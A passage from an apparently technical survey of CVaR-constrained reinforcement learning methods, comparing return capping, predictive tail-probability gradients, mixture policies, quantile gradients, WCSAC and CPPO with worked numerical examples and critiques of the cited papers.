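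In the Lagrangian algorithm, the weights apply to every average over trajectories. The multiplier $\lambda$ could benefit most. In the earlier example, $\lambda$ moved the wrong way in about a fifth of batches. Sampling exactly from the tail would reduce the standard deviation of the CVaR estimate from 0.62 to 0.10 and almost eliminate these errors. The $\lambda$-update should use unclipped weights because clipping biases the CVaR estimate, which makes training settle at the wrong level of risk.

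Oversampling the tail makes the reward gradient harder to estimate, because that gradient averages over all trajectories, including the calm flights with very large importance weights. A batch of 1,000 flights that works well for the tail may have an effective sample size of two for the reward gradient. Reserving part of each batch for ordinary episodes, as CeSoR already does, avoids this problem. But if they make up only 20% of a batch of 400, the reward gradient is estimated from 80 episodes.

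CeSoR's schedule could help with the flat tail that made the Lagrangian algorithm fail in the one-decision example. The agent there starts by taking the risky action, which costs 1, in half of all episodes. At $\varepsilon_m = 1$, its CVaR is the mean cost, 0.5, which just meets the limit. As $\varepsilon_m$ shrinks, the constraint allows the risky action with probability up to $\varepsilon_m/2$, and the tail becomes flat only when that probability reaches $\varepsilon_m$. If the policy adapts quickly enough to keep the probability below $\varepsilon_m$, it reaches the true optimum of 0.025, but if $\varepsilon_m$ falls too fast, the gradient vanishes as before. The quantile parameter $\eta$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ would also have to adapt to a constraint that changes for most of training.

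Tail-Influence Sampling would be most useful after training, to check whether the final policy's CVaR is below $\ell$. A 76% reduction in mean squared error halves the typical error, which matters when the CVaR is close to $\ell$. However, the method stores total costs on a fixed grid, and rounding can add an error of up to the number of steps times the grid spacing. With 20 steps and a spacing of 0.01, this error could reach 0.2, so a policy whose CVaR is within 0.2 of $\ell$ would need a finer grid. Using the method during training would take a lot of sampling, because the influences change with the policy and each new policy would need another pilot sample.

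## Learning from every trajectory

For agents that can't control the environment's randomness, four methods published between 2024 and 2026 sample trajectories as usual but also train the policy on those outside the tail. All four treat CVaR as the objective, so they need some adaptation to enforce a limit $\ell$ on it.

### Return capping

The simplest of these ideas is to keep every trajectory in the update but stop rewarding success beyond a certain point. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, maximise the expected return after cutting every return above a cap down to the cap. If the cost $C$ is minus the return and $\eta$ is minus the cap, the policy minimises

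$$\mathbb{E}[\max(C,\eta)] = \eta + \mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big].$$

For a fixed $\eta$, this has the same minimiser as the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression $F(\theta,\eta)$, which only multiplies the excess by $1/\varepsilon$. Mead and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ is the VaR of a CVaR-optimal policy $\theta^*$, every policy that minimises the capped objective is also CVaR-optimal. Their proof integrates over quantile levels, but the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a shorter one. With $\eta^*$ as the VaR of $\theta^*$, any policy $\theta$ satisfies

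$$F(\theta,\eta^*) \;\ge\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\theta^*) \;=\; F(\theta^*,\eta^*).$$

So $\theta^*$ minimises $F(\cdot,\eta^*)$, and any other minimiser must have the same CVaR. With the right cap, the reformulation adds no bias.

All trajectories that cost less than $\eta$ have the same capped cost, but they still affect the update because PPO subtracts the critic's prediction. A trajectory that ends below $\eta$ has a lower capped cost than average, so its actions become more likely. The critic's prediction varies with the state, so it can reduce the variance more than a constant baseline.

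The capped return also splits into rewards for single steps. If $R_t$ is the total reward up to step $t$, the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde r_t = \min(R_t, \text{cap}) - \min(R_{t-1}, \text{cap}).$$

Suppose an episode has rewards of 3, 4 and −2, and the cap is 5. The running totals are 3, 7 and 5, which become 3, 5 and 5 after capping, so the adjusted rewards are 3, 2 and 0. They sum to 5, the capped return. The final loss of 2 has no effect because it only brings the running total down to the cap. With rewards at every step, the update can evaluate each action using the rewards that follow it.

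The adjusted reward depends on the running total, so the critic must take that total as an input. The sum is exact only without discounting. Mead and colleagues list $\gamma = 0.99$ for their experiments, which reduces the weight of a reward at step 100 to 37%. Luo and Delage set $\gamma = 1$ when they reran the method, to keep the sum exact.

### Estimating the cap

Nobody knows the optimal policy's VaR in advance. After each batch, Mead and colleagues therefore move $\eta$ a fraction $\zeta$ of the way towards the batch's estimated VaR, $\hat\eta$, and apply an upper limit:

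$$\eta \leftarrow \min\big(\eta + \zeta(\hat\eta - \eta),\; \eta_{\max}\big).$$

The upper limit $\eta_{\max}$ deals with flat tails, where VaR equals the cost of a failure, so successes and failures have the same capped cost. Setting $\eta_{\max}$ slightly below the cost of a failure makes their capped costs differ again.

The limit must not fall below the optimal policy's VaR. Any policy's CVaR is high enough, because $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(\theta^*) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\theta^*) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\theta)$. Where possible, Mead and colleagues start with the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, which is easy to work out, and set the limit slightly lower, assuming that a useful policy does better. In one maze, doing nothing has a cost of 161, and they set the limit to 151.

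A badly wrong threshold $\eta$ changes the problem being solved. Training minimises the mean cost if $\eta$ is so low that every episode costs more, and it ignores differences between outcomes that should matter if $\eta$ is too high.

### Results for return capping

Mead and colleagues compared return capping to GCVaR and to CVaR-PPO, their own baseline, which applies PPO to only the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of trajectories.

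| Task | $\varepsilon$ | Return capping | CVaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0.2 | Best CVaR | Lower tail returns |
| Driving on a road network | 0.05 | Similar to the successful CVaR-PPO runs | 2 of 8 runs never learned to reach the goal |
| Continuous guarded maze | 0.05 | Safe path in 6 of 6 runs | Safe path in 2 of 6 runs, short path in 1, no goal in 3 |
| Grid version of the maze | 0.2 | Safe path in about half the steps | Safe path |
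| Lunar lander | 0.2 | Landed well on the safe side | Landed on the safe side, but too cautiously |

In the betting game, a player with 16 tokens makes six bets and wins each with probability 0.8. Always betting everything gives the highest average return but loses all 16 tokens in 74% of games. GCVaR learned to bet nothing. It also never reached the goal in the continuous maze and found no successful policy for the lander.

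In the lander task, landing on the right adds a bonus that averages 70 points, with a standard deviation of 100. In the worst fifth of cases, this bonus averages about −70, so an agent that optimizes CVaR should land on the left.

CVaR-PPO is a weaker method to compare against than it appears. It also trains its critic only on the tail, so the critic predicts roughly the tail average, CVaR, instead of VaR. For the ten costs used earlier, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that average is 14. The update would therefore make the episode with cost 8 more likely, because 8 is below 14, whereas the correct gradient with $\eta = 5$ makes it less likely. For the exponential cost at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, using CVaR as the baseline shrinks the gradient to a quarter of its true size.

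Return capping itself was sensitive to $\eta_{\max}$. In the betting and driving tasks, the best value was the optimal policy's VaR, as the theorem suggests. In both mazes, that value led the agent to take the short path past the guard. Mead and colleagues attribute this to the short path being easier to learn. They explain that a higher $\eta_{\max}$ makes the agent indifferent to path length at first, so it explores enough to find the safe route. For the lander, they had to set $\eta_{\max}$ to the CVaR of a policy trained to maximize mean return, and training that policy took another 400,000 steps. The theorem identifies the best policy for the correct cap but doesn't ensure that training finds it.

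### Predicting which episodes will end in the tail

Two episodes that are identical up to step $t$ should teach the agent the same thing about its actions so far, even if one later ends in disaster. Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, therefore weight each cost by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail:

$$Q_t = \mathbb{P}(C \ge \eta \mid \text{everything up to the end of step } t).$$

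Without discounting, this gives the exact identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q_t c_t\Big] - \eta\, Q_0, \qquad Q_0 = \mathbb{P}(C \ge \eta).$$

The excess equals $C - \eta$ if the episode ends in the tail and zero otherwise. Weighting $c_t$ by the probability at step $t$ that the episode will end in the tail, rather than by whether it does, leaves the expected contribution of $c_t$ unchanged. If $\eta$ is VaR and $C$ equals $\eta$ with probability zero, then $Q_0 = \varepsilon$ and the expected reweighted cost is $\varepsilon$ times CVaR.

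Suppose an episode has two independent steps. The first costs 0 or 4 and the second costs 0 or 3, each with equal probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\eta = 5$, only a total cost of 7 is in the tail. After a first cost of 4, the probability of reaching the tail is 0.5.

| Costs | Total | Cost counted only in the tail | Reweighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 | 7 | 7 | $0.5 \times 4 + 1 \times 3 = 5$ |
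| 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ |
| 0, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 1.75, which is $0.25 \times 7$. The reweighted column spreads the signal over two episodes and has less than half the variance.

For a policy based only on the current state, $Q_t$ depends only on the next state and on $C_t - \eta$, where $C_t$ is the cost so far. Kim and Min fit a model to predict $Q_t$ from these two inputs. Every trajectory provides a training example, even though only one in twenty ends in the tail at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They update the threshold, the predictor and the policy in parallel.

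Substituting $Q_t c_t$ for $c_t$ in an ordinary policy gradient gives the wrong answer. Suppose the policy in the example controls the probability $p$ of the second cost, and $p$ is currently 0.5. The expected excess over 5 is $0.5 \times p \times 2$, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. An ordinary gradient on the reweighted costs gives 1.5 because it omits two effects of raising $p$. The weight on the earlier cost of 4 rises, which adds 2 to the derivative, and $Q_0$ rises, which subtracts 2.5 through the term $-\eta Q_0$. Including both effects gives the correct value of 1.

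Kim and Min include a correction term for each effect, with multipliers that the user can fix or learn. The correct multiplier for the threshold term is VaR, so this term serves the same purpose as the VaR baseline in GCVaR. Omitting the corrections causes a bias that more data won't remove.

Discrete costs cause another error. The reweighted cost can differ from $\varepsilon$ times CVaR by up to $|\mathrm{VaR}|$ times the probability that the cost equals VaR. In the maze of Greenberg and colleagues, up to 90% of episodes cost exactly 32, so this bound can reach about 29, while $\varepsilon$ times CVaR is about 1.6.

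Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, turned the same idea into a value-based method on the augmented state. For a remaining allowance $b$, let $g(s,b,a)$ be the probability that the remaining cost reaches $b$, and let $f(s,b,a)$ be the expected remaining cost, counted only if it does. In costs, their recursion is

$$f(s,b,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(s',b-c,a') + g(s',b-c,a')\,c\big].$$

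The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected overshoot, $f - b\,g$. Each cost enters the recursion when it occurs, so the learning signal doesn't have to propagate back from the end of the episode. To counter blindness to success, the agent starts episodes with randomly varied allowances, which makes it take more risk in some episodes than in others.

### Mixing in a policy that ignores risk

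A driver on an empty motorway needs no special caution, and often only a few states call for it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, build this into the policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi^n(a \mid s).$$

The risk-neutral policy $\pi^n$ maximises the mean return, $\pi'$ is an adjustable policy, and $w(s)$ is the learned probability of using $\pi'$ in state $s$. Every trajectory goes into a buffer. Implicit Q-learning, an offline method that learns from stored data without further interaction, trains $\pi^n$ from this buffer. The CVaR gradient trains only $w$ and $\pi'$.

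The mixture therefore leaves the CVaR estimate unchanged, with the same bias and the same few tail trajectories, but it changes the behaviour that produces the trajectories. An agent that can already reach a goal has fewer identical failures, so its tail is less likely to be flat. In a grid maze, the safe route differed from the risk-neutral one mainly at the start, and the learned $w$ was high only there.

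Luo and colleagues used small batches. In the maze, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $N = 50$, five trajectories per batch were in the tail. GCVaR learned nothing useful. The mixture learned the safe route, but it was given the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance. On the lunar lander, the mixture had about the same mean return as an ordinary policy gradient but landed more often on the side without noise.

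They also ran tests on three simulated robots at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, with noisy rewards in part of the space. GCVaR learned to balance an inverted pendulum in the quiet region. On a running cheetah and a four-legged ant, GCVaR stayed near the starting point, whereas the mixture moved away from the noise. Luo and Delage later dropped the cheetah and the ant because policies could earn high returns by wandering near the start, which made risk-averse behaviour hard to define. This weakens the robot result, which relied on the final position as a sign of caution.

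The lander result also depends on the reward. In the 2024 version, the noise averages zero, so landing on the left gives as good a mean return as landing on the right, and the two goals don't conflict. When Mead and colleagues added a bonus averaging 70 for landing on the right, the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy. Luo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks in which only some states require caution.

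### Quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. Luo and Delage use this to write the objective in two ways at once. In costs, the policy minimises

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim U[0,\varepsilon]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(C)\big],$$

where $U[0,\varepsilon]$ is the uniform distribution and $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal for every policy, so $\omega$ doesn't affect which policy is best. It matters because the two terms have different gradient estimators, and the one for quantiles can use every trajectory.

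Quantiles have a Bellman equation that also works for choosing actions. With $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the lowest achievable quantile satisfies

$$q(s,\beta,a) = \mathrm{VaR}_\beta\Big[c + \gamma \min_{a'} q(s',u,a')\Big].$$

The random level $u$ works because a quantile function evaluated at a uniformly random level reproduces the whole distribution.

This equation avoids the problem that invalidated the corresponding recursion for CVaR. To keep the cost below some value in all but a fraction $\beta$ of episodes, an agent divides the permitted failures among the possible next states. It chooses both the division and its actions to minimise the quantile, and these two minimisations can be done in either order. For CVaR, the division of the tail is a maximisation, and swapping it with the minimisation over policies can change the result.

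The actor-critic algorithm trains a critic $v(s,\beta)$ that predicts the $\beta$-quantile of the remaining cost:

1. Draw $\beta_0$ uniformly from $[0,\varepsilon]$ and set the allowance to $z_0 = v(s_0,\beta_0)$.
2. After each cost, set $z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma$ and find the level $\beta_{t+1}$ at which the critic's quantile equals $z_{t+1}$.
3. Compute the advantage of the action, where a positive value is bad:
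$$A_t = \mathbb{P}_u\big(c_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1},u) > v(s_t,\beta_t)\big) - \beta_t.$$
4. Move $\theta$ against $(1-\omega)$ times the GCVaR gradient plus $\omega$ times the average over trajectories of $\sum_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$.
5. Update every quantile of the critic. Raise $v(s_t,\beta)$ in proportion to $1-\beta$ when the observed target is above it, and lower it in proportion to $\beta$ when the target is below.

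The level $\beta_t$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that the episode will exceed its allowance, which is essentially the tail probability $Q_t$ of Kim and Min. The advantage measures how much the step changed this probability. In the two-step example with a threshold of 5, a first cost of 0 lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0, so it contributes $-0.25$ even though the episode never comes near the tail.

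The full quantile-optimal policy depends on both $s$ and $\beta_t$. Luo and Delage found such a policy hard to learn reliably with neural networks, so theirs depends only on $s$, and they use $\beta_t$ only to compute the training signal. They show that if a unique optimal policy of this simpler kind exists, it is also optimal under its own critic. It is not known whether the updates reach that policy from an arbitrary starting point. In two of their three tasks, they reduced $\omega$ to zero during training, so the later updates used ordinary CVaR gradients.

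Their critic has only ten quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on. Only one of these lies in the tail at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and two do at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The quantile term therefore doesn't depend on how bad the worst 1% of episodes are, and only the GCVaR term does.

### A comparison on the same tasks

Luo and Delage tested all four methods in 2026, with batches of 20 trajectories and ten runs per method. They report the results as learning curves.

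| Method | Maze, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Lunar lander, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Inverted pendulum, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCVaR | Failed | Learned slowly | Learned slowly, avoided the noise |
| Return capping | High return, but not always the safe path | High return, less often on the safe side | High return, often in the noise |
| Predicted tail probability | Improved, then failed | Failed | High return, often in the noise |
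| Mixture | Not tested | Slightly better than GCVaR | Faster than GCVaR only |
| Quantile gradients | Safe path | Highest CVaR of return, nearly always on the safe side | High return, avoided the noise |

Quantile gradients did best, but some of the comparisons are less fair than they look. In the maze, return capping used the optimal policy's VaR as a fixed cap, the same choice that had led Mead and colleagues to the short path. The description of the predictive method mentions the reweighted rewards but not the correction terms, so the method may have failed in the maze because those terms were left out. Luo and Delage instead attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning a function of the accumulated reward. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

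The methods also rely on different assumptions:

| Method | Role of trajectories outside the tail | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Return capping | Count as better than average in the policy update | A suitable threshold |
| Predicted tail probability | Train the predictor, and the policy whenever the tail was a real possibility | An accurate predictor, correction terms and continuous costs |
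| Mixture | Train the risk-neutral part | Safe and risk-neutral actions agree in most states |
| Quantile gradients | Train the critic and, through it, the policy | An accurate quantile critic and a good policy that ignores past costs |

Return capping makes the mildest assumption, since its cap is a single number, which is easier to tune than a network. The mixture's assumption is the hardest to check, because checking it requires knowing roughly what the safe policy looks like.

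### Adding a limit and a moving multiplier

Return capping fits into the Lagrangian of Chow and colleagues without any change to the problem being solved. The capped cost and the penalty $(\lambda/\varepsilon)(C-\eta)^+$ depend on the same excess, so the penalty splits into steps in the same way:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\Big[(C_t-\eta)^+ - (C_{t-1}-\eta)^+\Big].$$

With $\eta = 5$ and successive costs of 3, 4 and 2, the excess of the total cost over $\eta$ grows by 0, 2 and 2, so the agent receives a penalty at each step that adds to the excess instead of at the end.

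The penalty is still sparse, however, because a non-negative cost starts below the threshold $\eta$ and the penalty stays at zero until the total passes $\eta$, which seldom happens. By contrast, a return that builds up from zero towards a positive cap produces a signal at every step. Learning from success also matters less here, because the reward term already uses every trajectory.

The upper limit on $\eta$ is more useful, and $\eta_{\max} = \ell$ is always valid because any policy that meets the constraint has a VaR of at most $\ell$. This limit fixes the earlier one-decision example, in which the risky action went unpenalized because $\eta$ had risen to that action's cost of 1. With $\ell = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit holds $\eta$ at 0.5, so each risky episode incurs a penalty of $10\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1, the policy takes the risky action less often. More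 generally, a flat tail above $\ell$ can no longer cancel the penalty.

The predictive method gives denser feedback because a cost below the threshold affects the penalty if it makes a tail outcome more likely. Its predictor depends on the policy and on $\eta$ but not directly on $\lambda$ or $\ell$, so changing $\lambda$ only rescales the penalty. Kim and Min's threshold update also has no factor of $\lambda$, so $\eta$ keeps tracking VaR while the constraint is slack. The correction terms are still necessary because the penalty gradient may point in the wrong direction without them, and $\lambda$ can only compensate for an error in its size.

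In a mixture, $\pi^n$ would maximise reward and ignore the cost, so it wouldn't depend on $\lambda$. It would be the right policy whenever the constraint is slack, but it may also be the most dangerous policy available. Suppose each episode visits 20 states where $\pi^n$ always picks an unsafe action. A mixture that follows a safe $\pi'$ with probability $w = 0.95$ in each state would then take at least one unsafe action in 64% of episodes. Keeping that share below 5% requires $w$ above 0.997 in all 20 states.

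With the plain quantile loss, the quantile and CVaR gradients have different scales. The advantage measures changes in a probability, while $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of cost. Converting the advantage to units of cost requires dividing it by the density of the cost at the quantile, which the algorithm doesn't do. For an exponential cost with mean 1, the CVaR gradient at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is 4.0, but the quantile term at level 0.05 is only 0.15. At $\omega = 0.5$, the combined penalty gradient is about 2.1, so $\lambda$ has to be almost twice as large to have the same effect as with the CVaR gradient alone. When $\omega$ later falls to zero, the penalty nearly doubles and the policy becomes too cautious until $\lambda$ comes down. Training should therefore continue well after $\omega$ reaches zero.

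None of the four methods puts more trajectories in the tail, so the estimate of $F - \ell$ used to update $\lambda$ is just as noisy as before. Using the reweighted costs for that estimate could make it noisier. In the two-step example, the reweighted costs have a standard deviation of 2.0 per episode, compared with 0.9 for the plain excess. A quantile critic learns from all the data and could estimate CVaR at the start of an episode by averaging its tail quantiles, but with only one or two quantiles in the tail, the estimate is too unreliable to check against $\ell$.

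## Critics that model the cost distribution, and trust regions

Several deep reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a critic for their tail estimate, because a critic can learn from old data as well as from the current batch. Yang and colleagues introduced one of these algorithms, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), in 2021, and later papers often extend it or compare against it. WCSAC builds on soft actor-critic, which stores every transition in a replay buffer, trains its critics on random samples from the buffer, and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. WCSAC adds a cost critic that predicts the mean and variance of the future cost, and computes CVaR from them with a formula for the normal distribution.

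### CVaR from a mean and a variance

Suppose that the future cost after action $a$ in state $s$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s,a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(z)}{\varepsilon}\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The tail of a standard normal variable starts at $z$. Since $x\varphi(x)$ is minus the derivative of $\varphi(x)$, its integral from $z$ to infinity is $\varphi(z)$, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the tail average. The factor in front of $\sigma$ is 1.75 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.42 at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving that describes WCSAC, prints $\Phi$ where $\Phi^{-1}$ belongs, which would give a factor of 3.45 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

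Unlike the excess $(C-\eta)^+$, the mean and variance don't require the critic to know the accumulated cost. If $C'$ is the cost from the next state onwards, then $(c+\gamma C')^2 = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,C' + \gamma^2 C'^2$. The expected future cost $Q_C$ and the expected squared future cost $S$ therefore both have Bellman equations on the ordinary state:

$$Q_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c + \gamma Q_C(s',a')\big], \qquad S(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c^2 + 2\gamma c\,Q_C(s',a') + \gamma^2 S(s',a')\big].$$

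The variance is $S - Q_C^2$. The actor maximises the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the estimated CVaR, plus the bonus for varied actions. Soft actor-critic updates the actor by differentiating the critics with respect to the action, so every sampled state contributes to the update, whether or not its episode ended in the tail.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already used a Gaussian critic for the reward. Its policy takes the tail fraction as an input, and training draws a new fraction at random for each episode. Each update therefore requires many CVaR values, so the algorithm needs a formula that is quick to compute. The paper justifies the normal distribution on the grounds that a collision penalty bounds the loss, which makes a thin tail not very restrictive, and that the approximation applies to one state–action pair at a time.

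### How wrong the normal tail can be

For the exponentially distributed cost with mean 1, the normal formula gives a CVaR of 3.06 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but the true value is 4.00. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it gives 3.67 instead of 5.61. With 1,000 trajectories at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula's estimate is less noisy than the average over the worst trajectories, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 0.20. But collecting more data does not remove the 0.93 shortfall.

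The formula can also overstate the risk. A cost that is 0 or 10 with equal probability has a CVaR of 10 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but the formula gives 12.

Tangri and Calliess checked the normal approximation on policies that their own algorithm had trained for two simulated robots. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, and PointGoal is a robot that must reach a target without entering hazardous areas. The cost limit was a median of 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. If costs were normally distributed, the probability of exceeding the limit would be about $10^{-9}$ on EcoAnt and $10^{-7}$ on PointGoal. The policies actually exceeded it in roughly one episode in a thousand on EcoAnt and one in a hundred on PointGoal, which is about $2\times10^6$ and $3\times10^4$ times the predicted rates.

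These factors compare probabilities far out in the tail, where a normal density is tiny. The error in CVaR is much smaller, because a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a CVaR of at most $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, the expression in the stricter condition of Tangri and Calliess.

| $\varepsilon$ | Standard deviations above the mean, normal formula | Highest possible for any distribution |
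|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a policy whose cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 meets a CVaR limit of 35 under the formula for normally distributed costs, but its true CVaR could be as high as 80.

### Quantile critics

A quantile critic learns the shape of the cost distribution instead of assuming it is normal. According to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the 2023 version of WCSAC does this with an implicit quantile network. The network takes a level $u$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs $q(s,a,u)$, the cost that the agent exceeds with probability $u$. Training compares this output with a target $c + \gamma\, q(s',a',u')$, where $u'$ is another random level. The output moves up and down by the same unequal steps as in Luo and Delage's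 quantile critic, so at $u = 0.05$ it settles where 5% of the targets are above it.

To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws levels between 0 and $\varepsilon$ and averages the outputs. Unlike a critic with ten fixed quantiles, it can draw any number of levels in the tail, but more levels don't supply more bad outcomes. In the exponential example with 1,000 trajectories, a sample median is typically off by 0.03, while an estimate of the cost that only 1% of trajectories exceed is typically off by 0.31. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* models extreme reward and cost samples with extreme value theory, which describes the shapes that the far tail of a distribution can approach. This is a compromise between fitting a normal curve to all the data and assuming nothing about the shape.

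A critic's errors can also affect the multiplier. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* criticises WCSAC for updating $\lambda$ from the critic's own risk estimate. If the limit is 10 and the critic estimates CVaR at 8 when it is really 14, $\lambda$ falls when it should rise. The paper instead bases the penalty on the agent's actual performance, which removes the critic's bias from the $\lambda$-update but brings back the noise of averaging over a few bad episodes.

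An overestimate is harder to correct, because a policy that avoids a region collects no data there. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore gives WCSAC a second policy for gathering data. This policy shifts its actions towards those with a high upper estimate of the reward and a low lower estimate of the cost's CVaR. It explores regions that the main policy may have rejected too early, but this increases risk during training.

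Some algorithms with a quantile critic use the tail only to set the size of the penalty. *Residual Whole-Body Control for Contact-Aware Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Phase-Conditioned Motion Priors* limits the average of the critic's CVaR estimates over time steps, but its actor update penalises the expected cost. Suppose one action always costs 2, and another costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ their CVaRs are 2 and 10, so a limit of 5 rules out the second action. But the second action's expected cost is only 1, so the actor update penalises it less than the first, and the difference grows as the violation raises $\lambda$.

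### The tail from one state and the tail over an episode

WCSAC's critic estimates the CVaR of the future cost from a given state and action. *GIN* describes WCSAC's constraint as requiring this estimate to be at most $\ell$ at every time step. The constraint $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \ell$ instead applies to the distribution of total cost per episode, and neither condition implies the other.

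A check on the remaining cost leaves out the cost already incurred. With $\ell = 10$, an agent that has accumulated a cost of 9 and faces a remaining CVaR of 5 passes the check, although its total may well exceed 10. The check can also be too strict. Suppose 1% of episodes reach a state with a remaining cost of 20, and all other episodes have zero cost. The check fails in that state, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the CVaR over all episodes is only $0.01 \times 20/0.1 = 2$.

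If the starting state is random, applying the CVaR limit only from each episode's starting state doesn't guarantee that the CVaR over all episodes meets the limit. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and two equally likely starting states. From the first, the cost is 100 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. From the second, it is always 10. Each state has a CVaR of 10. Over all episodes, the worst 20% consists of the 1% that cost 100 and a further 19% that cost 10, so the CVaR is $(0.01\times100 + 0.19\times10)/0.2 = 14.5$. It is higher because the first state's own worst 20% includes episodes that cost 0, and the tail over all episodes replaces these with episodes from the second state that cost 10.

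A designer may want a state-by-state limit, for example if the agent should be reasonably safe wherever it ends up. But meeting this limit is only weak evidence that the agent meets the episode constraint, which requires a separate test on complete episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) runs such a test. It trains a Gaussian WCSAC with the state–action estimate at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a fixed $\lambda$ of 5, then judges safety by the measured costs of 100 evaluation episodes, ten of which make up the tail.

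### CPPO and the limit that moves

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces CVaR proximal policy optimization (CPPO), which combines PPO with the Lagrangian of Chow and colleagues and estimates the tail from complete trajectories. The original algorithm has no separate cost and limits the lower tail of the reward, so $C = -R$ in the notation used here. A robot that earns a high reward by brushing past obstacles easily satisfies this constraint unless the collisions lower its reward.

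Ying and colleagues chose this constraint for robustness. They prove that a change in the environment's dynamics, or in what the agent observes, can reduce the expected reward by an amount that depends on the gap between the values of the best and worst states. Raising the worst values narrows this gap, and they use CVaR as a milder version of the minimum. The constraint is only loosely connected to the gap, because the CVaR of the episode returns controls only the values of starting states, while the gap covers all states.

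The threshold and the multiplier follow the updates described earlier. The policy update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \zeta_\theta\Big[\nabla_\theta J_{\text{clip}}(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^N (C_i-\eta)^+\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau_i)\Big].$$

$J_{\text{clip}}$ is PPO's reward objective. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new action probability to the old one, and clips the ratio so that the objective gives no incentive to move it far from 1. The CVaR penalty has no critic, so it still depends on about $\varepsilon N$ trajectories, and it has no clip, so it can move the policy a long way in one update. It also has no probability ratio, so its gradient estimate is correct only for the policy that gathered the batch. The gradient in the paper's main text is correct, but the detailed pseudo-code in the appendix gives the reward term the wrong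 sign, which would make the agent minimise its reward.

Ying and colleagues also change the limit after each training batch, setting it to the average cost of the worst $K$ of the $N$ trajectories, with $K/N$ larger than $\varepsilon$. For the ten costs used throughout (0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20), with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $K = 4$, the new limit is $(20+8+5+4)/4 = 9.25$, while CVaR is 14. Averaging over a larger share of bad episodes gives a value below CVaR unless the tail is flat, so a policy that has stopped changing still violates its limit, and $\lambda$ keeps rising. The method therefore keeps pushing the policy to improve the tail, but it does not enforce a limit chosen by the user.

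Their only guarantee about the constrained policy is a lower bound on its reward. If no trajectory earns more than $M$, the unconstrained optimum earns $J^*$ on average, and some policy meets the limit, then the best constrained policy earns at least $(J^* - (1-\varepsilon)M)/\varepsilon$. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 50 for $J^* = 95$ but $-50$ for $J^* = 85$. Later comparisons, including those of Tangri and Calliess, use CPPO with a fixed limit on a separate cost, which makes it a true CVaR-constrained method.

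### A local model in place of the multiplier

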